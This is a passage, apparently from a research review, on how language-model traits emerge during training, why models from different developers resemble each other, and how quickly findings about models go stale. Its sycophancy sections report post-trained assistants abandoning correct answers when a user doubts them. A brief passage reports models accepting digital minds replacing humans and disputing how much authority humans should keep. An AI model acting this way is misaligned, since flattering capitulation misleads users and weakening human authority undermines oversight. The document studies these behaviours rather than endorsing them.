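A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous token, so a head that puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1. Trott used English stories to run this test on nine seeds of Pythia models at four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and recorded the highest-scoring head at each of 16 checkpoints.

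In models of every size, strong attention to the previous token emerged around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds. In larger models, the rise began earlier, was steeper and peaked higher. The score measures only where a head directs its attention, not what the head contributes to the model's predictions.

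All these models share a training schedule, which may explain some of the agreement about timing. Developers usually begin with very small adjustments to the weights and increase the size of the adjustments over a warm-up period. In the PolyPythias, this period ends at around step 2,000, close to several of the changes described above. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up may have influenced their results. The order of events is better supported than the exact steps, because Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in models from different training setups.

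### Stereotypes and word statistics

Some behavioral traits may follow directly from word statistics. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. A model counts as biased if it assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability in over half the pairs.

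In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, this preference developed mostly in the first 6.8% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level through mid-training and post-training, with small changes in some types of bias. To find the source, the researchers measured how strongly words are associated in the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

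PMI is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. From step 2,000 onward, the models' preference for a stereotype was stronger where the training data associated the words more strongly. The correlation was absent before training and grew as the models got better at predicting text. This fits the researchers' explanation that models pick up stereotypes as part of learning which words go together, but a correlation can't confirm it.

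Bias developed in much the same way across ten training runs of a Pythia model with different random seeds, though some types of bias ended at quite different levels. This is better evidence of regularity than exists for most dispositions. But the test compares the probabilities of two sentences, so it is about as close to word prediction as a test of a disposition can be. When Yahia and colleagues used a test that required answers to questions, early checkpoints often failed to give valid ones. Tests of other traits face the same difficulty, since an early checkpoint may seem to lack a trait only because it can't give valid answers.

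### Persona vectors in early checkpoints

Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided relying on an early model's answers alone by looking for traits in its internal activity. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait. The researchers had a model write some passages that showed the trait and others that showed its opposite, and then subtracted the averages:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity with its opposite

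They could then add a multiple of v to the network's activity while it generated text, which is called steering. If steering makes the text more malicious, for example, the direction has some influence on malice.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so the researchers described a character called Alex as cruel or kind. The model continued a sentence about Alex, such as one that begins with Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet. Another model scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. They tested malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humor this way at 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

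The first usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent text. At 0.22%, steering toward malice was already about as effective as it would ever be, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because malice is simple and common online, whereas humor requires skills the base model is still acquiring.

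The early directions still differed a lot from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (an angle of 73 degrees). But they were clearly related, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles. Later directions generally steered the finished assistant more strongly than early ones.

These results show that the model could portray a trait early in training, not that it tended to display it. In Olmo 3, for example, steering toward sycophancy became less effective after DPO, but Blank and colleagues found that the model abandoned correct answers much more often at the same stage. The strength of a persona vector is therefore a poor guide to how sycophantic a model is.

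A trait can also have more than one direction. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a direction for malice from descriptions, from stories and from dialogues, the three directions had cosine similarities below 0.5, yet all three steered the model. They then repeated the main experiment on Apertus, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights. Directions from its first available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, could again steer the base model. Most also steered the finished assistant, but malice directions from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it. How long an early direction remains useful evidently depends on the trait and the training recipe.

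### Two kinds of sycophancy

Behavioral tests give a clearer answer for sycophancy. Yao and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints from five model families with 7 or 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) and found two behaviors that begin at different stages of training.

The first is deference to a claim in the prompt. The researchers put a sentence before each multiple-choice question, saying for instance that a professor, a stranger or the user thought the answer was B. They then ranked the sentences by how far each one moved the model toward the named option. For ten pairs of sentences, such as one citing a professor and one citing an unreliable stranger, they checked whether a base model and the assistant trained from it ranked the two in the same order. Across five pairs of models and four datasets, the base model and assistant agreed in 196 of 200 comparisons.

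Models therefore learn which sources to believe mainly before post-training. The differences between sources were small in base models. Post-training increased them several-fold in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in the models built on Llama 3.1.

The second behavior is abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how firmly each model held its answer. The base models mostly kept their answers, abandoning at most 20% in nearly every group. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of those in the firmest group.

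All the post-trained checkpoints gave way to some extent, including those trained only with SFT, but the effect of later stages varied by model. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew from SFT to DPO and again in the final model. In Tülu 3, it was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. Blank and colleagues likewise found that DPO had opposite effects in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, so a developer can't assume that the same stage is always responsible.

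Post-trained models also gave in to a user's wrong claim much more often when it came after their answer. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, they chose the wrong option on 12% to 52% of questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. When the user said the same thing after the model had answered, they switched on 61% to 100%. OLMo 2's post-trained checkpoints gave up all of their firmest answers, while Qwen2.5's assistant gave up nearly all its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

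The boundary between the two stages is less certain than these figures suggest. Only three base models could take the conversation test, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion weights gave in to a simple challenge about half the time. The result could depend on model size or on how researchers present a conversation to a model that hasn't learned to hold one. Many base models have also already been trained on assistant-like text, as Olmo 3 was in mid-training.

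### Emotion concepts in Olmo 3

Another trait may take shape during mid-training. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), people and models rated 270 everyday situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant each situation was and how much effort it required. Each situation was linked to one of 15 emotions. The researchers measured how much the ratings varied between situations linked to the same emotion, and how far apart the ratings for different emotions were.

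All eight models in the main comparison showed less variety within each emotion than people did, and sharper differences between emotions. For example, a model might treat every case of guilt as much the same, and as very different from every case of shame. The researchers then tested six checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Variety within each emotion was low at every stage. After pretraining, the differences between emotions were smaller than in people. They were much larger after mid-training and hardly changed in post-training, which mainly made the model more certain of each rating.

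The model's ability could explain part of this pattern. A model that doesn't understand the rating questions might give similar ratings to everything, which would lead to low variety within emotions and small differences between them. Olmo 3 improved a lot in mid-training, when its mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8, according to Ettinger and colleagues. The sharper differences may therefore have appeared when the model became able to use the scales, even if it had learned the concepts earlier.

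### How far the results extend

The comparisons between seeds cover models with at most 410 million weights, far smaller than today's leading models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion weights each, but its checkpoints aren't public. Within the tested range, larger models differ less across seeds, as Trott has also found for several other behaviors. If that trend continues, predictions about the training of large models could be more reliable than results from small models suggest. Confirming this would require repeated training runs at a larger scale.

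Character may also develop less regularly than word prediction. Pretraining trains every model to match the statistics of human text, so it isn't surprising that different seeds and even different architectures pass through similar phases. In post-training, developers choose different examples, preferences and rewards, so models don't share a target. Stereotypes, which follow word statistics closely, developed similarly across seeds. The studies of persona vectors and sycophancy followed only one line of checkpoints for each model, so we can't tell from them whether another seed would have acquired the same traits at the same time.

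Developers benefit most from knowing which traits they can test before post-training. They can test a base model for the stereotypes it has absorbed and the sources it tends to treat as reliable. But a base model's steadiness in conversation predicts the assistant's behavior poorly, so developers have to wait until at least the end of SFT to test for steadiness, and they should repeat the test after every later stage.

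## Do separately trained models share traits, and why?

Two runs of the same training recipe resemble each other partly because they differ only in their random seed. Several studies have also found strong resemblances between models from different companies, even though those models differ in data, architecture and post-training as well. If the cause is something all these training regimes have in common, a law about the training process could cover models from every developer. But the resemblance might also arise because the models learned from one another's outputs, or because the tests push them toward the same answers.

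### A bleaker view of the world

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). The first has 18 statements about the world, and each answer is scored from 0 to 5. It measures whether someone sees the world as safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (having intentions), and gives an overall score for how good they think the world is. More than 5,000 adults had already taken it, so the models can be compared with people.

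On average, the models scored below people on all four scales. The gap was widest for "alive" and narrowest for "enticing", and the models varied less than people did. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, with scores near the human average on every scale but "alive". The human participants were volunteers, mostly English speakers in the United States, so the comparison may not hold for people elsewhere.

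The second questionnaire has 42 questions about matters such as human nature and the source of morality, with 119 positions in all. Each model took it ten times. For 53 of the positions, either every model chose the position every time or no model ever did. For instance, all eight called the social and political order unjust, and human nature both rational and irrational. This count somewhat overstates the agreement, because when all the models give the same answer to a question, each answer they reject also counts as an agreement. Nobody has collected human norms for this questionnaire, so we don't know whether eight people would agree less.

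Two models gave different answers to 22% of the questions on average, while one model that took the questionnaire twice changed 13% of its answers. A single model's inconsistency could therefore account for much of the disagreement between models.

In June 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey, which measures social and cultural values, to 25 leading models. Its headline said that the models' values were very different from most people's. That alone doesn't show that the models resemble each other, since they could differ from people in different directions. The questionnaire about the world is better evidence that they do, because most of the models differed from people in the same direction.

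### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Resemblance also shows up when models write freely. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists by their cosine similarity:

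similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Similarity scores are close to 1 for responses with the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When two different models answered the same request, their responses had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Responses to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. For example, when asked to describe a line of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

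In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that responses to different requests are too easy a comparison. Two responses to the same request share a subject and a tone even if they express different ideas. In the original data, such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. But those pairs were repeated responses from one model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble one another.

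The best-known example in the original study was a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a common human choice. Testing this would require human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some from paid participants online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

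The models also differed somewhat in how they wrote. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about 8 models on average. They would have come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote a response, and from just one if no two models ever wrote alike.

### Values that converge as models improve

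Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. From the choices they estimated how much each model values each outcome:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

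Here μ is the average value a model places on an outcome, and σ² is how much that value varies from one choice to the next. Φ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the two averages are equal. Each model has a list of 500 values. The lists were more similar for models with higher scores on a general knowledge test, including models from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes this.

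The trend has a less interesting possible explanation. Weaker models were also less consistent, for example preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and random inconsistency makes any two lists look less alike. Test theory has a formula for this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability is the correlation a model's list would have with a second list from the same model. Suppose the true correlation between any two models' values is 0.8. Two weak models with reliabilities of 0.4 would show a correlation of 0.32, and two strong ones with reliabilities of 0.9 would show 0.72. Values would seem to converge as models get stronger, even though both pairs are equally similar. Researchers could check for this by correcting each correlation for the two models' reliabilities.

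A second concern is that the format requires the model to pick one option. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that the cultural values models express in surveys are unstable and depend on formatting. The Center for AI Safety, the organization behind *Utility Engineering*, still uses the same format for newer models in its *AI Values Dashboard*.

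### Where the models differ

Answers to the worldview questionnaire also differed clearly between models. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, endorsed collectivism, the view that a group's goals come before an individual's. The models also disagreed about whether morality has a source beyond human life and whether tradition is a source of knowledge.

Country of origin doesn't fully predict how a model answers, though. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. Some of the Chinese models criticized the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

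Models also differ on personality tests. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a standard personality test to six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The models differed significantly on every Big Five trait except neuroticism. The researchers link the differences partly to architecture, but the models also had different training data, and the study did not separate the two effects.

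Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as emotional or logical. The commercial models described much the same character, and the android Data from *Star Trek* was among its closest matches in fiction. The open models' self-ratings were noisier and more scattered. Several of these models were small, so inconsistent answers could again be making models look different.

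*What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) reports a small exploratory test in which model families broadly agreed about the long-term future. Most were fairly comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans in some scenarios. They disagreed more about how much authority humans should keep and about how to enforce a pause in AI development.

Models also differ in how they talk to copies of themselves. Lopez-Sola and colleagues let two copies of the same model talk freely for 60 messages. Copies of Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drifted into spiritual or meditative language in the first half. Copies of Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Models from four companies therefore share this habit, but the two Anthropic models differ.

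### Five explanations for resemblance

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Common text | Base models already share the trait, and models trained on different text share it less |
| Common post-training | Base models lack the trait, and post-training moves them all in the same direction |
| Learning from other models' outputs | A model most resembles the models whose outputs it learned from |
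| One best solution to the task | Resemblance grows with ability, even between models with different data |
| Artifact of the questionnaire | Resemblance disappears when the wording or format changes, and doesn't extend to behavior |

Different traits may have different causes. Shared training text may explain the river metaphor. It explains the bleak worldview less easily, because people wrote that text and people rate the world more favorably than the models do. It could still be the cause if people's writing is gloomier than their questionnaire answers.

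Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested part of the artifact explanation by rewording all 18 statements about the world. The eight models' scores barely changed, and scores on the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.99, so the resemblance doesn't depend on the exact wording, which the models might have seen in training. It could still depend on the format, or on a shared way of answering such questions.

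Han and colleagues give a reason to take that second possibility seriously. They compared 12 assistants' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior in tasks measuring tendencies such as risk-taking and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, about what chance would produce. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. Models that give the same answers about themselves may therefore still behave differently. However, a questionnaire artifact can't explain the shared drift toward spiritual language, which appeared in free conversation.

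### Testing one explanation with Llama 3.1

To find out where the bleak worldview comes from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the questionnaire about the world to the Llama 3.1 70B base model and to the assistant Meta trained from it. Both models should score low if the bleakness comes from pretraining text, but only the assistant should if it comes from post-training.

The base model scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it for "enticing". The assistant scored about the same on "enticing" but significantly lower on the other three, close to the eight models in the main study. For Llama, the result favors post-training as the explanation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous. They also cite work on smaller open models, in which removing the internal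 direction that produces refusals moved answers on belief surveys closer to people's.

The base model's scores are less reliable than the assistant's. Its answers varied more, so the researchers gave it the questionnaire 20 times instead of 10. A model that answered at random would average 2.5 on every scale. The human averages are 2.9 for "safe" and 3.0 for "alive", with standard deviations of about 1, so random answers would fall within the normal human range on those two scales. They would fall slightly below it for "good" and well below it for "enticing". The base model did better than random answers would, so its answers weren't purely random, but noise could have made it look more like people than it was.

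The test also covers only one pair of models, and Llama was not among the eight. Han and colleagues provide broader evidence on other traits, using six base models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Ai2 and their assistant versions. The assistants rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did, and their answers were more consistent on most traits. This fits the idea that different companies' post-training shifts models in the same direction. Noise is a problem here too, because a base model that answers haphazardly will score near the middle of each scale, so any assistant with clear answers will seem to have moved away from the middle.

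Developers may produce similar assistants without sharing any data because they want, and reward, the same qualities. When Prama and colleagues reviewed what developers had published about their models, the traits they found most often included being knowledgeable, competent and obedient.

### Learning from other models' outputs

Models can also acquire traits from one another. Ai2 used responses from Qwen models and judgments by GPT-4.1 to train Olmo 3, so Olmo could have acquired traits from both during DPO. If this is a major cause of resemblance, a model should resemble the one that supplied its training examples more than it resembles others with similar pretraining text.

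The most similar pairs of models that Jiang and colleagues found include DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, with a similarity of 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, at 0.81. They mention shared data and text written by other models as possible causes, but the companies haven't published enough about their training to tell which, if either, is responsible.

The Llama comparison doesn't rule out inheritance from other models either. Developers often include other models' outputs in post-training data, so a change at that stage could come from those examples or from the training method. Newer base models may also pick up assistants' habits during pretraining from chatbot text on the web. Testing a base model trained only on text from before chatbots were common would help separate this cause from the influence of human writing.

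### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The most ambitious explanation is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Texts and pictures are like different shadows of one world, so networks trained on either could form similar representations of it.

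Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to favor simple solutions. To measure convergence, they took pictures with captions and looked up each picture's nearest neighbors in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model:

alignment = (neighbors in common) / (neighbors examined)

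Huh and colleagues measured alignment as the share of nearest neighbors that two models have in common, so 2 shared neighbors out of 10 gives a score of 0.2. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models. Neither kind of model had learned from the other's data, so shared training text can't easily explain this. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with much left to explain.

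*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises an objection much like the one against *Artificial Hivemind*. Some similarity measures rise with network size, even when the networks have nothing in common. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure. The networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbors, so a more modest version of the hypothesis survives.

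Even the full hypothesis would not explain most dispositions, because it concerns how networks represent the world. Two models could represent the world identically but differ in how readily they flatter a user. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' values may converge as their representations of facts do. Facts about the world constrain a good model's beliefs about rivers or prices, but they don't determine whether a group's goals should come before an individual's. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, both capable models, answer that question differently. Which values are best for a model to have depends on what developers reward, so explaining shared values still requires looking at post-training.

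### Shared mistakes

Wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. Two good models will agree on the right answer to a question because it is right, but there are usually many ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three equally tempting wrong options, they would agree 33% of the time by chance.

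Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as expected if they share data or methods. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Learning about the same reality should make models agree on truths, so it doesn't readily explain why they also share errors.

However, wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one reflects a popular misconception, people who have never met will choose it too, so 33% is too low a baseline. Some test questions also have incorrect official answers. Two capable models would both answer these questions correctly and count as sharing a mistake. Both problems could produce some of the correlation among strong models without any shared training.

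### Why eight models can count as fewer than two

These common causes affect how much anyone can conclude from several models that agree. Suppose a trait has an average value μ over all the ways people might build a language model. A particular model's value is then

trait = μ + c + e

where c is the effect of ingredients that all current models share, such as web text and similar post-training, and e is peculiar to the model. Let r be the share of the variance that comes from c, which is also the correlation between two models. If a single model's trait has a variance of 1, the average over n models has a variance of

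r + (1 − r)/n

Testing more models shrinks the second term but never the first. The average of m independent models would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With eight models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 8/4.5, so the eight models are as informative about μ as about 1.8 independent ones. At the same correlation, a hundred models would be equivalent to about 1.98 independent ones, and adding more would never raise the figure above 2.

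The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody can estimate r from the eight models alone, because c is the same in all of them and doesn't contribute to their differences. A narrow spread of scores shows that e is small, but not whether the common value reflects μ or c. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not independent, and they mostly report how many models agree and how each model changes under different conditions. The same reasoning applies when someone asks several assistants for a second opinion. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little diversity if their training overlaps.

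How much this matters depends on the question. If a developer wants to know what the next assistant will be like, and it will be made with the usual ingredients, then c is part of the answer and eight models are good evidence. But at this correlation, eight models amount to fewer than two independent observations for someone who wants to know whether language models in general see the world as bleak. The evidence supports a claim about assistants as companies currently make them, and that claim could stop being true if companies changed a common ingredient.

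When six developers' models share a trait, the cause is probably something their training has in common, because random seeds and one developer's private choices are unlikely to explain it. But the resemblance alone doesn't show which common part of the training is responsible. The Llama comparison was more informative because it used one model, before and after a single part of its training.

Differences between models help explain a trait only if the models are alike in most other ways. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models both endorse collectivism, but the two companies may also both train on more Chinese text, give similar instructions to the people who rate responses, and follow the same regulations. One company's model may also have learned from the other's. Experiments that swap training data between models can separate these possible causes by changing one at a time.

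## How long do findings about one model hold?

A trait that many companies' models share today may be missing from their next versions. Findings about a particular model can go out of date because researchers lose access to the model, stop using it, or test its successors and get a different result. Only a different result counts against the finding as a claim about language models in general, and even then the original measurement remains true of the original weights.

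### Access to old versions

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) checked in August 2026 whether anyone could still repeat a study from about ten weeks earlier. Sarkar had used a commercial service that hosts open models to study how consistently models identify the structure of a prompt. The service had withdrawn 10 of the 15 models the study named, three on 16 June and seven on 15 July. These included four of the eight models in the main comparison.

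Because these models were open, anyone with the weights and enough hardware could still run them. By contrast, Sarkar mentions two researchers who could no longer rerun the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, a closed version of GPT-3. Others can still partly check Sarkar's own results by reanalyzing the 293 raw outputs the study kept.

A model can also change while keeping its name. Sarkar requested models by name and couldn't verify which weights produced the answers. A new result doesn't always mean new weights, though, because identical requests often got different answers. The average overlap between repeated answers ranged from 39% to 96% across models.

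### How long researchers use a model

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured how quickly scientists move on from one model to the next. The study covers 62 models and 108,514 papers that cite them, of which 22,504 used a model as part of their method, for instance to classify documents. Use of a typical model rises after its release, peaks and then declines. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays at or above half the peak, and relates it to the year of release:

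log(lifespan) = a + b · (release year)

The fitted value of b means that lifespan is 23% shorter for each later year of release. A model released three years after another would have a lifespan 0.46 times as long (0.77³). The time from release to peak use is 27% shorter for each later year. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 reached it after a year and a half. Release year predicted both measures better than a model's size, architecture or openness did.

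The data end in 2025, too early to show a 2023 model peaking after four years. Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models' lifespans look too short. But the trend toward shorter lifespans weakened only modestly when Trišović required a longer observation period.

These figures measure the adoption of models, not the validity of findings about them. A finding can stay true of a model's successors long after scientists have stopped using the original, or turn out to be false of a successor while the original is still popular. Researchers have to retest findings on successive versions to learn how long they hold.

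### Trick questions

The best-known finding to disappear concerns questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat colony doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, it fills half the cave after 59 days, but many people say 30. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 such questions to people and to ten OpenAI models. They wrote new versions of the classic questions so the models couldn't repeat answers from their training data.

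| Respondent | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | under 5% | 15% |
| GPT-3 curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that were wrong in other ways, because they didn't understand the questions. As models improved, they first became able to make the human mistake and then stopped making it. Someone who had tested only the GPT-3 models would have concluded that larger models are more prone to this error. The rise also appeared in models from other developers. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that BLOOM and LLaMA gave the tempting answer 56% and 63% of the time.

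Researchers first posted the paper as *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* in December 2022. While they were still revising it, their finding stopped holding for newer models. The abstract now also covers GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

The reason for the change is uncertain. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, but this explains only part of their success. When the researchers told them to give only a short answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised davinci-003's accuracy on one type of question from 2% to 92%. The ChatGPT models may therefore have learned from similar problems in training, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about that training to check.

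*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports, in passing and without figures, that the classic errors had gone by 2026. Its main experiment shows that a related weakness remains. The experiment tested eight recent models on probability problems, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on textbook exercises but 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. Disguising famous paradoxes without changing the underlying mathematics reduced performance by more than 20%.

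One of their problems is a reversed version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the new version, two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car. The contestant wants one particular sheep, but the host can't tell the two apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the other two that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

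If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. The chance of the host revealing it was one half if the door hides the car, and zero if the door hides the ordinary sheep. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the contestant already has the special sheep, so the contestant should not switch. Several models still gave the famous answer, "switch".

The finding that language models fall for tempting answers no longer holds for familiar questions, but it still partly holds for unfamiliar ones. Even the disguised problems may understate the weakness, because some of the stronger models recognized the original puzzles.

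### Biases in decisions

Other human biases have no such clear trend. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026), eight assistants from 2024 made decisions in pairs of scenarios that differed in a detail meant to trigger a bias. Average bias ranged from 0.34 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means strong bias. The researchers averaged the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so these figures also count random variation as bias.

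*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a study in which models gave answers consistent with a bias in 18% to 57% of cases. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less susceptible to the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. They were no less susceptible to the other biases.

A newer model can also show more biases than its predecessor. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 reproduced 7 of 16 effects found in a sample of people, and the later V4-Flash reproduced 11. The models were acting as "digital twins" of particular people, so V4-Flash may simply have been better at imitating them. None of the DeepSeek models reproduced the framing effect.

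### Reasoning about what others know

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. In a classic test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone moves it, and the subject must say where the character will look for it. Researchers reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks. Because the test is famous, a model might pass by recognizing it.

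Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a game in which a model has to act on such knowledge. Players watch objects move between containers but miss whatever happens while they are out of the room. The model can then tell another player what a container holds, ask another player, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point and a correct final answer gains one, so telling a teammate is worthwhile only if the teammate doesn't already know. Always choosing the same action would be right half the time.

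Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. The most recent models matched people on tasks that depended on what other players knew. But every model failed to recognize when it had missed something itself, and newer models were no better at this than older ones.

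These results depend heavily on the conditions. With written reasoning, even the older models did well on the tasks about other players, and some recent models also recognized their own ignorance. When Ackerman directly asked six models, including GPT-4o, the classic question about where a teammate would look, they answered correctly 99.7% of the time. The results therefore show that models from before mid-2025 failed to act on other players' knowledge in this game when they couldn't reason in writing, but not that they lack theory of mind in general.

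When a newer model lacks a bias, older models may have lacked it too. The curse of knowledge is people's tendency to let what they know affect their judgment of what someone else believes. In a paper collected in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested for it with a story about a violin that someone moves while its owner is away. GPT-5 answered almost perfectly and showed no such bias. The older GPT-4o-mini ignored the owner's beliefs altogether, and GPT-4o sometimes confused the container with its position. Neither of these two models showed the human bias, so we can't say that GPT-5 overcame it.

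### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A finding about a model can stop being true within months, even if the product keeps the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The most striking result in its first draft was a drop in accuracy at recognizing prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American repeated these figures in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

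Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in that test were prime, and they tried 500 numbers that were not. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". A model that switched from one guess to the other would seem to lose all its skill on a test of only primes, even if it could never tell primes from other numbers.

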